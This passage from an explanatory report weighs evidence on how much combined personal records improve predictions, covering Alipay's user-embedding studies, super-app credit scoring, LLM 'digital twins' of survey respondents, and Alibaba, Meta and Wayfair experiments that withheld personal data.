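| Clicking on concert content | 0.5844 | 0.5568 |

Scores vary widely around the average of 0.8225. The result for concerts is not much better than guessing. Ant Forest use is far easier to predict, probably because people who played it last month tend to keep playing, but Yuan and colleagues do not report comparing their model with a rule that repeats past behavior. They state that their system performed best on all ten tasks, but their figures show three earlier systems well ahead on logins.

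Some task names suggest more than the tests measured. A user counts as sensitive to big sales after any interaction with big-sale content during the test period, so the task measures how well the model predicts clicks, not uplift. In the fraud and money-laundering tasks, the positive cases are users whom Alipay's own controls had flagged or confirmed, so a high AUC may partly mean that the model reproduces those controls' decisions.

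When Yuan and colleagues tuned the model for takeout interest, its attention to payment bills rose by 26%, which they interpret as a sign that purchasing power matters most for this task. Attention weights set how strongly the model mixes each input into its next calculation. They do not establish how much an input contributes to the result, because a heavily weighted input may repeat information the model already has, or later calculations may not use it. The tuning that shifted attention toward bills raised the AUC for takeout only from 0.8799 to 0.8811.

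The paper's ablations do not show what the bills contribute. Removing some of the summaries barely changed the average AUC, but the ablations kept the events from all six kinds of record.

### How much each kind of record adds

Two related Ant papers did remove data. The system that Dou and colleagues built lets a marketer describe a target audience in one sentence and selects matching users. They trained it without one group of records at a time and measured the share of users it classified correctly:

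| Task | All records | Without bills, mini-apps and navigation | Without the structured table | Without searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of account theft | 88.6% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 83.6% |
| Clicking on an app | 96.0% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| Being active in an app | 61.9% | 52.6% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| Willingness to rent a phone | 67.6% | 58.7% | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Willingness to use credit | 84.3% | 76.7% | 93.5% | 79.9% |

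On average, accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points without bills, mini-apps and navigation, and by 6.0 points without searches. Dou and colleagues conclude that every source helps, but one of their figures contradicts this. Accuracy at predicting willingness to use credit rose from 84.3% to 93.5% without the structured table. This is surprising, since a table that records financial irregularities should be especially useful for that task. Either the table made the model's predictions worse or the figure is a mistake, and the paper does not discuss it.

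They also compared embeddings built from one source with embeddings built from several. Averaged over the same five tasks, the AUC was 0.799 with the structured table alone, 0.815 with searches alone and 0.892 with the better-documented of two systems that use only behavior records. Placing embeddings from the different sources side by side gave 0.899, less than 0.01 above the best single source. Ant's full method gave 0.926, so most of the improvement came from a better way of combining the data and training on it.

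Gao and colleagues divided the data differently. They removed either all behavior records, including searches, or the structured table, and measured AUC on six tasks:

| Task | All records | Without behavior records | Without the structured table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on Ant Forest | 0.9714 | 0.9495 | 0.9716 |
| Paying for games | 0.9792 | 0.9658 | 0.9818 |
| Using public transit | 0.7038 | 0.6639 | 0.6997 |
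| Purchasing power | 0.9557 | 0.9464 | 0.9532 |
| Food preferences | 0.8525 | 0.8115 | 0.8512 |
| Film preferences | 0.8592 | 0.7624 | 0.8553 |

Removing the behavior records lowered AUC by an average of 0.037, while removing the table lowered it by less than 0.002. The two sources contain much of the same information about purchasing power. The table alone predicts it with an AUC of 0.9464, the behavior records alone with 0.9532, and both together with 0.9557. For film preferences, the behavior records contain a lot of information that the table lacks.

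None of these comparisons removes a domain, because bills, mini-apps and searches each mix food, travel, health and entertainment. The results therefore do not show how much knowing about Lin's train journeys would improve a forecast of her dinner orders.

The way a company joins records can matter as much as which records it has. In *User Representation via Cross Multi-source Behavior Pre-training for Mobile Games* (September 2026), Yang, Qiao and colleagues studied users of phones made by the Chinese company OPPO. The records came from three sources: launches, installations and removals of games on the phone; activity in OPPO's app store; and activity in its game center. For predicting who would start playing the older game *Mini World*, the AUC was 0.8542 with all three sources, 0.8485 without the app store and game center, and 0.8278 without the records of games on the phone. Simply merging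 all three sources into a single timeline gave an AUC of 0.8366, which was lower than leaving out the app store and game center.

For a new game, *Crystal of Atlan*, removing either group of records lowered the AUC to about 0.872. The model scored 0.8906 with basic profile features and no behavior records, so it did worse with partial behavior data than with none. The size of the drop is uncertain because Yang and colleagues report the full model's AUC as 0.8956 in one place and 0.9056 in another. All three sources mainly concern apps and games, so the study is closer to a test of several records from one domain than a test of a cross-domain profile.

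### Delivery orders in credit scoring

Lending research offers a clearer comparison between using data from one domain and from several, and it predates Ant's current system by years. In *Super-App Behavioral Patterns in Credit Risk Models* (2020), Roa, Correa-Bahnsen and colleagues tested whether super-app records could improve on the score from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. Four of the six authors worked for Rappi, a Colombian super-app. The study covered 50,000 super-app users in one Latin American country, where 5% defaulted, and 30,000 in another, where 9% did.

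The app records covered food and grocery deliveries, rides, payments and transfers, along with facts such as the brand of a user's phone. Roa and colleagues trained one model on the bureau score, one on the app records and one on both. In both countries, the app records predicted default less well than the bureau score, but the combined model did best. In the second country, adding app records raised a measure called KS by about 10 percentage points. KS is the largest gap, over all possible cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers that a model flags.

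The financial gains varied more. Roa and colleagues estimated the lender's savings relative to the cheaper of two blanket policies, lending to everyone or to nobody. Adding app records raised these savings by 9.0 percentage points in the first country but only 2.3 in the second.

Failed payments for deliveries were among the most useful signals. Customers with more of them had a higher risk of default, perhaps because a declined card is an early sign of money trouble. People who gave large tips also defaulted more often. Roa and colleagues warned that a lender that used this pattern would give customers a reason to stop tipping, and suggested that regulators might forbid such variables.

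This is evidence that records of daily life can add to a credit history. Roa and colleagues added all the app records at once, so the result does not separate the effect of food records from that of transport records. The people in the data had already received loans, so the results may not hold for applicants whom lenders would normally reject. Yet one of the researchers' main hopes for this kind of data was to reach people with little or no credit history.

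*Super-App environments*, by Correa-Bahnsen, Zarruk and colleagues, summarizes two follow-up studies. One connected users who had sent each other money or who shared a device, payment card, card type or delivery area. Some of these connections improved predictions of default, and 9 of the 20 most important variables in the fullest model came from them. A score of this kind depends partly on other people, so if Lin sends her sister money, her sister's canceled orders could change Lin's credit score.

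In the other study, which estimated income, app records alone did better than bureau data, with an average error more than one percentage point lower. Meals from exclusive restaurants pointed to a high income, while frequent discounts and small tips pointed to a low one. A large tip can therefore help a customer in one prediction and hurt them in another, because it suggests both a higher income and a higher risk of default.

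### The live test on cash loans

Alipay promotes a cash-loan product through automated phone calls. Yuan and colleagues report a test in which Alipay randomly assigned users to two groups for two weeks. It used the embeddings to time calls to one group for when each person was likely to be available and responsive. It called the other group at fixed times or according to simple rules.

The embeddings raised the drawdown rate, which measures how often users took out money, by 12.5%. The average outstanding balance per user rose 5.3%. Visits to the product's page rose 4.2%, and visits to the page for taking out money rose 17.7%.

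Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence of influence than any of the prediction results. The two groups should have differed only in how Alipay timed its calls, so using a combined profile caused people to borrow more. Dou and colleagues report a 30% higher click rate for an audience selected for its interest in selling used cars, but they do not describe the comparison, and a better-chosen audience can click more without anyone changing their behavior. OPPO's live test, which covered 2.89 million users, measured only whether predictions improved, not whether people installed more games.

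The size of the effect is harder to judge because Yuan and colleagues do not give the number of users, the rates in each group or the margins of error. If the 12.5% is a relative increase, as seems likely, it could mean a rise from 2% of users to 2.25%, or from 20% to 22.5%.

The test also does not isolate the value of combining records, because the comparison group's calls did not use a single-domain profile. A record of when Lin answered earlier calls might have been enough to choose a good time. Before the live test, Ant's engineers compared the embeddings with the company's best existing model for predicting who would respond to a call. That model, which used hand-built features, had an AUC of 0.636, and the tuned embeddings had 0.686. The live test used a weaker comparison, fixed times and rules, so the 12.5% includes whatever the older model could already have achieved. Alibaba's homepage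 experiment, covered in a later section, comes closer to isolating the value of personal data, because it withheld such data from some users' recommendations.

The results also don't explain why better timing led to more borrowing. If all the increases are relative and refer to the same groups, visits to the page for taking out money rose about 13% more than visits to the product page, so better timing did more than bring extra people to the product. Perhaps the calls reached people when they had time to finish an application, which would be convenient for them. The calls may also have reached people when they were short of money or too tired to think it over. Yuan and colleagues say that the system aimed for times when people were available and responsive, but a model trained to find responsive moments could pick up either pattern.

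We don't know whether the borrowers benefited. Yuan and colleagues do not report what the loans cost, how many people repaid late or whether anyone regretted borrowing, and two weeks would be too short to observe most defaults. A higher balance is good for a lender if people repay, but for Lin, a loan could cover an urgent pharmacy bill or leave her with a debt she would otherwise have avoided.

In a second live test, Ant added the embeddings to its model of who would fall behind on credit. The model's KS, a measure of how well it separates these borrowers from the rest, improved by 1.96%. This could help borrowers if it stops the company from lending to people who cannot repay, but Yuan and colleagues report no outcomes for borrowers. Together, the two tests show that the same system can help Ant decide both when to offer someone a loan and how risky that loan would be.

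### Ant's account of its data safeguards

Yuan and colleagues state that their experiments followed Alipay's privacy and security policies. Ant encrypted the data and embeddings, restricted access to them and logged who used them, to prevent unauthorized access or linkage. Dou and colleagues state that their research datasets contained no personally identifiable information and that Ant destroyed them after the experiments. They describe the information available in Alipay as non-sensitive, but Cai and colleagues inferred from mini-app use and taps alone whether users were married, had children or owned property.

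These safeguards protect the records against leaks and misuse by insiders, but they do not restrict what Ant itself may do with the profiles. Chinese law imposes some duties, which a later section covers. Yang and colleagues report that OPPO's users had signed agreements authorizing the use of their data. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues mention asking users for permission to use their records this way. Removing names from a research dataset offers little protection in the live system, which has to connect each profile to a real person to call them about a loan.

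## Digital twins and whether a longer personal record improves prediction

Ant could train its models on large numbers of users whose later actions it already knew. An assistant that has just gained access to Lin's accounts must rely mostly on what it can read about her. Researchers study a similar situation with digital twins, which are language models given one person's past answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. If twins become more accurate as their records grow, an assistant might also predict Lin better once she connects more accounts.

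The comparison is imperfect because most of these records are survey answers. They cover many sides of a person but don't include behavioral data such as train tickets or dinner orders.

### The Twin-2K-500 dataset

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four rounds, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. Of the 500 questions in the first three rounds, 279 were on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences such as patience and attitude to risk, and 14 on demographics. Another 48 came from classic experiments on errors in judgment, and the remaining 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

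The fourth round repeated the 88 questions on judgment and prices, to measure how consistently people answer. The researchers left these questions out of the twins' records. They gave the rest of each person's answers to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and asked it to fill in the missing ones. For a question with two options, a prediction scores 1 if it matches the person's answer and 0 if it doesn't. For a question with a scale:

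accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

The twins' accuracy was 71.72%. People who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72%, so Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached 87.67% of human consistency. That figure can make the twins seem closer to copies of people than they are, because random answers scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of human consistency. The twins' accuracy was a little more than halfway between that of random answers and people's own consistency.

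### Full profiles against demographics

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the twins on new material. They invited the same people back for 19 studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes and covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The twins, now running on the larger GPT-4.1, answered the same questions, each with its person's complete record of about 128,000 characters. For comparison, the researchers also ran the model with only the 14 demographic answers, and with no personal information.

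| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, ability and preferences added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with 14 demographic facts. The difference was 0.002, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.37). Even with no information about the person, the model's accuracy was within 0.014 of its accuracy with the full profile.

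The full profile did improve the correlation, which Peng and colleagues calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged. Predictions with a correlation of 0.197 would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for demographics alone. The model without personal information scored above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.

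Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results. The models in use at the end of 2026 are newer and may do better.

### How high accuracy can hide ignorance of the person

Suppose Lin and two coworkers rate their interest in a new job from 1 to 7, and answer 3, 4 and 5. A model that predicts 4 for everybody is off by an average of two-thirds of a point out of a possible six, which gives an accuracy of 0.89, but it cannot tell the three apart. A second model predicts 1, 2 and 3. It is off by two points each time, so its accuracy is only 0.67, but it puts them in the right order, with a correlation of 1. A recruiter with time to call only one person would be better off with the second model, because it identifies who is most interested.

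Accuracy is therefore high whenever most people answer alike and the model knows the usual answer. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) checked how much of the twins' success came from this by predicting each person's answer as the average of other people's answers to the same question. This rule, which uses no information about the individual, beat the language model in all four datasets by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. When they reconstructed the original Twin-2K-500 test, the average answer reached 92.6% of human consistency and the twins reached 89.0%.

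The rule needs other people's answers, which a researcher asking a new question would not have. A platform with millions of users usually has them.

Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the twin's, leaving only how that person differs from others. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins with full profiles accounted for 4.44% of these differences, compared with 2.19% for twins given only demographics and 0.10% for twins given no personal information. The longer record roughly doubled the share explained, but from a very low level. This small gain is real, because the share fell to almost zero when the researchers swapped the predictions among participants.

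### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues list five ways the twins misrepresent people. They call the first insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of the model without personal information than to those of the actual people. The second is stereotyping, since the full-profile twins' answers were even closer to those of twins that had only demographics.

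The third is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The fourth is ideological bias. The twins showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts did.

The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, matters most to anyone who wants to test ways of influencing people on their twins first. The twins had information that their humans lacked and made fewer of the usual errors of judgment. Toubia and colleagues had found the same with a hypothetical vaccine that carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins. In a new experiment by Peng and colleagues, the twins also did not show a default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected, although they showed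 it strongly in a famous older experiment that was probably in the model's training data. A company that tested a preselected hotel on Lin's twin could badly misjudge how Lin would react.

### Whether a longer record helps

The most favorable results for longer records come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that covers work, health, income, housing, family and other areas of life. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants with three openly available models. They started with 38 demographic facts, added as many as 728 other answers in four equal steps, and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions.

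Accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points from the shortest record to the longest, and the correlation rose by about 0.22. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. That correlation is three times the figure from Peng and colleagues and is enough to put two people in the right order about 70% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the second and third steps. The last 182 answers raised the correlation by less than 0.01 on average, and some steps made predictions worse. Gemma 4, the model with the best final accuracy, fell from 74.8% with demographics to 70.5% after the first step before recovering.

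A fuller record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions that were hardest for the model to predict without personal information, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest third. Adding answers in random order worked about as well as starting with the questions that divide people most.

Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that their survey reveals more about individuals per question than the personality and ability tests in Twin-2K-500. The questions used to test the twins may also matter. Kinzinger and Hartmann drew theirs at random from the same survey, so a twin asked about someone's job had usually seen that person's other answers about work. Peng and colleagues wrote new studies, often on subjects the record did not cover. Nobody has separated these explanations. Kinzinger and Hartmann also did not compare their twins with predicting the average answer, which beat the twins elsewhere.

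The length of the text matters less for prediction than the information it keeps. When Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary a tenth as long, which gave test scores and percentile ranks instead of every answer, the twins did about as well. In the German study, two of the three models were six to seven points less accurate with a prose summary than with the original questions and answers. The summary had turned precise ratings into vague descriptions, such as "does not" for the lowest of six ratings.

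Ordinary writing helped even less reliably. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. The posts sometimes reduced the error a lot and sometimes didn't help. For openness, the small model Gemma was off by 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.47 without them. The error did not fall steadily as the researchers gave the models more of a person's posts.

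The models also made large errors for unusual people, which the averages don't show. GPT-4's error for openness was 0.50 overall, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The models tended to give typical answers, so they were far more accurate for some people than for others. This is limited evidence about current assistants because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the other models were small, and the detailed test of text length with GPT-4 covered only six people.

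### Why models trained on behavior seem to do better

Alipay's tuned embeddings reached an average AUC of 0.82 on ten tasks, far above the 56% chance of ordering two people correctly in the Peng study. The figures are not strictly comparable, since AUC only compares people whose outcomes differ. Still, there could be a real gap because the twins predict survey answers instead of recorded actions, work from a prompt instead of training, and are tested on new questions instead of repeated habits.

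Noise in people's survey answers is not the main reason the digital twins predicted them poorly. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, which people answered about four weeks apart. They estimate that 61.2% of the variation in how individuals differ from the average is stable and 38.8% is noise, but the twins captured only 5.28% of the total variation. This does not show whether actions are easier to predict than answers, which would require predicting both for the same people with the same model.

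The nearest comparison comes from *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026), in which researchers at the software company Amity trained a language model on the purchases of 1,500 customers of a retailer. On four kinds of shopping decision, such as whether a customer would buy a product or respond to a discount, the model averaged 88.7%, compared with 80.1% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. A related version, trained on grocery survey data, scored 71.7% on Twin-2K-500 questions, compared with 70.6% for GPT-5.5. The advantage from training was much larger for shopping decisions, but the two tests also differed in their people, questions and training data.

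Ahn and colleagues gave the twins' records to a simple linear model and trained it on other participants' answers to the target question. The model accounted for 15.35% of individual differences in Twin-2K-500, about three times the twins' share, so the records held information that the language model had not used. In the newer studies, the linear model accounted for 9.00%, about twice the twins' share. Peng and colleagues ran a similar test with a more flexible method and up to 650 training participants, and the correlation stayed below 0.29. Part of the problem, then, is that these records contain little information about the new questions, however well a model uses them.

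Ahn and colleagues examined two language models that other researchers had tuned on people's answers to survey questions other than those being tested, and both captured less of what was specific to each person than the untuned versions did. In a separate collection of 210 social science experiments, a tuned model explained 7.57% of individual differences in the experiments used for training but only 0.73% in those left out of training. *SYN-DIGITS (2026)* describes a way to correct a twin's predictions using the person's real answers to related questions. The best version raised correlations by 11% to 417%, though a weak correlation can still be weak after a large percentage increase.

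Repetition is the best-supported explanation. In Twin-2K-500, most of what is stable about people's answers is specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part, while the digital twins recovered about 10%. Behavioral models can often draw on a person's earlier behavior of the same kind, as in Alipay's forecasts of who will play Ant Forest. Amity tested its model on other shopping trips by the same 1,500 customers whose purchases it was trained on.

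Information closely related to the question also helps. On ten questions about support for public policies, the twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation between individuals, compared with 0.4 points on 29 questions on other topics. The two sets of questions contained similar amounts of stable, question-specific variation. The records included each person's party and political ideology, which plausibly explains the difference, though Ahn and colleagues could not establish whether the records lacked relevant facts for the other questions or the model failed to use them.

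None of these experiments removes one area of life from the record to measure its contribution. But they suggest that connecting more accounts helps an assistant mainly by making it more likely to have information closely related to the question. For example, a single message in which Lin told her sister she might leave her job may help predict whether she will leave more than years of dinner orders would.

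## What platforms lose when personal data is withheld

A platform can measure the effect of personal data on purchases by withholding the data from a live system for some randomly chosen users. Alibaba has done this with its shopping homepage, and Meta with ads on Facebook and Instagram.

### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba ran an experiment on 555,800 customers who opened its shopping app. For about half of them, the homepage recommender could not use any personal data. For the other half, the control group, it worked as usual. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Alibaba.

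In the group without personal data, the recommender could not use customers' demographic details or their past browsing, clicks and purchases. It ran the same algorithm and kept its data on products and sellers, according to *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same test. With only that data, it mostly showed popular products. The 1,000 products it showed most often accounted for almost 90% of product views. The number of different products on the homepage fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun is a professor.

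People clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw, compared with 4.5% in the control group, and the number of purchases from the homepage was 86% lower. CKGSB's figures show that small and medium-sized sellers lost more than leading ones:

| Change on the homepage without personal data | All sellers | Small and medium-sized sellers | Leading sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product views | −33.6% | −54% | −27% |
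| Sales value | −81.1% | −90% | −79% |

A popular product appeals to many kinds of people, but a niche seller needs the recommender to find the few who might want something unusual. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a university summary of the study, describes large merchants as not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% drop in sales. Purchases fell most among women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns.

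These losses apply only to the homepage. The search bar worked as before, and people who did not find what they wanted on the homepage used it more. For every 100 yuan that the control group spent through the homepage, the group without personal data spent 19 yuan there but an extra 43 yuan through search. Search recovered a little over half of the lost sales. The companion paper reports that purchases through search rose by 6.4%, which implies that the control group spent about 670 yuan through search for every 100 through the homepage. On these figures, total sales through the two channels fell by only about 5%.

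*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports that the Alibaba test lasted seven hours. Some customers may therefore have bought the same things the next day, and Alibaba had no time to design a better homepage without personal data.

Other platforms may have less to lose. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a 34-day test on a news service in which personalization raised the share of displayed articles that readers clicked by between 7 and 8 percentage points. But the share rose partly because readers saw fewer articles, and clicks per reader rose only slightly.

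Alibaba's test also reveals little about cross-domain profiles, because the company removed almost all its data on each customer at once, and most of that data came from one domain, shopping.

### Meta's ads without purchase data from elsewhere

Meta's experiment removed a narrower set of data, the records that advertisers send it. The company can see what people do on Facebook and Instagram, but most purchases happen on other companies' websites and apps. It learns about these purchases from code that advertisers install. If Lin buys shoes from a retailer that uses this code, Meta receives a record of the sale. It uses such records to predict who else is likely to buy the shoes and shows them the retailer's ads.

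Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, measured what this data is worth to advertisers. Their experiment ran for one week in the fall of 2021 and covered 70,909 ad campaigns. Two of the four authors, Wernerfelt and Robert Moakler, worked for Meta during the research. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block publication over its results.

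For each campaign, the researchers took two random samples of the target audience, each with 5% of the people and 5% of the budget. In one sample, Meta kept aiming the ads at people who were likely to buy. In the other, it aimed them at people who were likely to click, something it can learn from its own apps. Meta still recorded purchases in both samples, so the researchers could compare the results.

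Each sample had its own control group, a random 10% of people who could not receive the campaign's ad. Whenever the ad won the automatic auction for a space on one of their screens, Meta showed the runner-up's ad instead. Some people in the control group bought the product anyway, and the researchers used their purchase rate to work out how many incremental customers the ad brought in, meaning people who bought because of it:

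incremental customers = buyers among people sent the ad − (number of people sent the ad × purchase rate in the control group)

Suppose a shoe retailer spends $1,000 to send its ad to 9,000 people, and 90 of them buy. In a control group that isn't sent the ad, 7 out of 1,000 people buy. At that rate, 63 of the 9,000 would have bought without the ad, so it brought in 27 incremental customers at about $37 each. A retailer that divided its spending by all 90 buyers would think each customer had cost about $11.

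With purchase data, the median campaign gained 26.2 incremental customers per $1,000 spent, at $38.16 each. When Meta aimed the ads at likely clickers instead, the median drop was 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting the median drop from the median gain leaves about 20 customers per $1,000, at $49.93 each, or 31% more per customer.

About a tenth of campaigns would have gained more customers by aiming for clicks instead of purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that Meta's purchase predictions sometimes pick out people who were going to buy anyway. A food-delivery company makes the same mistake when it sends coupons to regular customers who would have ordered without them.

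The researchers also conclude that losing the data hurts small advertisers most. The median small advertiser lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 spent on ads, compared with 3.8 for large ones. But small advertisers' ads had worked much better before, so their cost per customer rose less, by 28% compared with 39%.

Six months later, Wernerfelt and colleagues examined another week of purchases by the same people. An incremental customer that week had cost $112.69 with purchase data and would have cost 37% more, or $154.77, without it. The advantage of using the data therefore lasted well beyond the first sale.

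### How close this comes to the value of another domain

Meta's experiment is better than Alibaba's for judging the value of data from an additional domain. Alibaba's test removed all personal data from its recommender, so it measured the value of having any. Meta kept using all the data from its own apps and only stopped using data on purchases made elsewhere to choose who saw the ads, so the 31% is closer to the marginal value of that purchase data.

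It is not a clean measure of that value, however. Meta's models still used some outside data, because removing all of it was impractical. Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore consider their estimate a likely lower bound on the cost of losing all such data. Also, the data Meta gave up was mainly feedback on who bought the advertised product. A platform that added Lin's train journeys to its profile of her would get background information about her life, which might be worth much more or much less than such feedback.

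*The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) compares location and behavioral data using records from an in-app advertising platform in a large Asian country. Location data was most valuable when the platform had only a short behavioral history for a user, and adding it then improved ad targeting by almost 20%. If this holds more widely, data from a second domain would help most with new users, and a company that already has years of Lin's purchases would gain less from her travel records.

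### What publishers earn from tracking

Advertising prices offer another way to value different kinds of data. When someone opens a web page, its publisher can auction the ad space, and advertisers base their bids partly on what they know about the visitor. In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, Laub, Miller and Skiera (2023) analyzed 42 million ad views on the sites of 111 publishers over two weeks in April 2016.

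In a study by Laub and colleagues, publishers earned an average of $0.69 per thousand ad views when advertisers could track the user and $0.28 when they could not, about 60% less. Much of this gap came from differences in the ads, websites, advertisers and users' devices. After accounting for these, they estimate that prices were 18% lower without tracking, or about 12 cents per thousand views. The study was observational, so people who blocked tracking may have differed in other ways that affected prices.

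Nearly all of the value came from the user identifier, a number that lets advertisers recognize the same person. Browsing history added only about 0.3 cents per thousand views. The identifier alone lets an advertiser check whether someone who saw an ad later bought the product, and avoid showing the same ad too often. This fits the Meta result, where the valuable data was also a record of who bought.

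Browsing history may affect people more than its low price suggests. Laub and colleagues suggest that the price may be low because few advertisers compete for any one type of user, and because the intermediaries who run the targeting may keep most of the extra money. For about 2% of users, browsing history raised the price substantially. The researchers also measured browsing history crudely, by counting visits to sites in 13 topic categories.

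A more recent field experiment, *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025), found a larger loss. It covered more than 200 million ad views across more than 5,000 publishers. Removing third-party cookies, the small files that outside companies use to recognize a browser across sites, reduced publishers' revenue by 29.1%. Google's proposed replacement, Privacy Sandbox, recovered only 4.2% of the lost revenue.

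Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes a Privacy Sandbox tool that gave advertisers information about a person's interests without revealing their detailed browsing history. Few companies had adopted the new tools, and they made ads load more slowly, so the experiment's poor result doesn't show that interests are worth little without an identifier. Google has since abandoned the project.

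These losses may be temporary. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, followed ad prices for about a year after Apple began blocking third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. Revenue per ad view on iPhones at first fell relative to Android phones, then recovered. Revenue from desktop computers, where advertisers could still track most people, rose for a while.

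The study was not a randomized experiment, and it measured revenue per view instead of total revenue. The recovery also doesn't mean that advertisers could do without the data. Kircher and colleagues think the industry found other ways to track people, in which case the block did little for privacy. Legal limits on combining data, which a later section covers, could fail in the same way.

The Meta experiment could not measure this kind of adjustment. It estimated what would happen if one advertiser stopped using purchase data while its competitors kept using it. If all advertisers lost the data at once, ad prices would change and Meta would have a strong reason to develop new methods.

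### Better matching or more power over purchases

The Alibaba and Meta experiments show that personal data changes what people buy. The data may help people find things they want, or it may give platforms more power over what people buy, which they can use for their own benefit. For example, regulators worry that a platform could show higher-margin products to customers who pay less attention to price.

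Alibaba's test contains evidence for both readings. Without personal data, the homepage showed 91% fewer clothes, and people looked at 9% more clothes through search. People typed longer, more specific searches when the homepage showed fewer products of a kind they had been interested in before. These customers apparently knew what they wanted, and the personalized homepage had been saving them the trouble of looking for it.

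The same homepage showed about four times as much furniture and groceries, including cushions, tableware and garbage bags. People then looked at 26% more of these products through search, and their searches tended to be more general. Yuan, Chen and colleagues conclude that the recommendations created new demand. The recommender used no personal data, so a platform can influence what Lin looks for without a profile of her, though a profile might let it choose which new wants to encourage.

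Search made up for only about half of the lost homepage sales. The other half may have been impulse purchases that the personalized homepage would have prompted, or things people would have been glad to discover but did not know to search for, and the sales figures are the same in either case.

Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, provides the best evidence for the matching reading. In an experiment covering 9 million people from January 2020 to December 2021, it showed some customers product rankings based on their browsing and others a standard list of bestsellers. Korganbekova and Zuber, the second of whom worked for Wayfair, found that customers with personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category.

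Returns were lower with personalization, which is hard to explain if it mainly pushed people into purchases they regretted. But returning a sofa is a nuisance, and people keep many things they regret buying. A repeat purchase may also just mean that someone who bought two dining chairs needed two more. MSI's *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), an announcement of a talk on the study, reports that tracking also led people to buy more expensive items, although Wayfair's profits came mostly from repeat purchases. Wayfair personalized each category using only browsing in that category, so the study doesn't show the effect of combining records from different parts of a person's life.

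Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated how much customers would lose if browsers deleted their history after seven days of inactivity, as Apple's Safari can. In their model, consumer welfare, the dollar value of the benefit people get from shopping on the site, fell from $25 to $18. But the model infers what people value from what they click on and buy. If a platform talked Lin into a chair she didn't need, her purchase would count as evidence that she wanted it. Estimates of this kind therefore assume that platforms use personal data to match people with things they want, and can't test whether that is true.

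Meta's six-month result is open to the same doubt. People still buying after six months may like the product. Wernerfelt and colleagues point out that follow-up ads, habit or addiction could also explain the continued purchases, and they draw no firm conclusion about whether customers benefited.

### Measurements that could settle it

To distinguish matching people with products from steering them, researchers would have to follow the randomized groups for longer and find out how the purchases turned out. The most informative purchases are the extra ones the data caused, and comparing the groups shows how these turned out on average.

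Suppose that, without personal data, 60 out of 1,000 shoppers buy something and 3 of them regret it a month later. With personal data, 100 out of 1,000 buy and 13 regret it. Overall, 13% of the buyers in the second group have regrets, which may not sound alarming. But the 40 extra purchases came with 10 extra regrets:

regret rate of the extra purchases = (13 − 3) / (100 − 60) = 25%

This assumes that the data did not change how satisfied the other 60 buyers were. If it helped some of them find better products, the true rate for the extra purchases would be higher than 25%. Researchers could do the same calculation with returns, or with the number of buyers who say they would not buy the item again at the same price.

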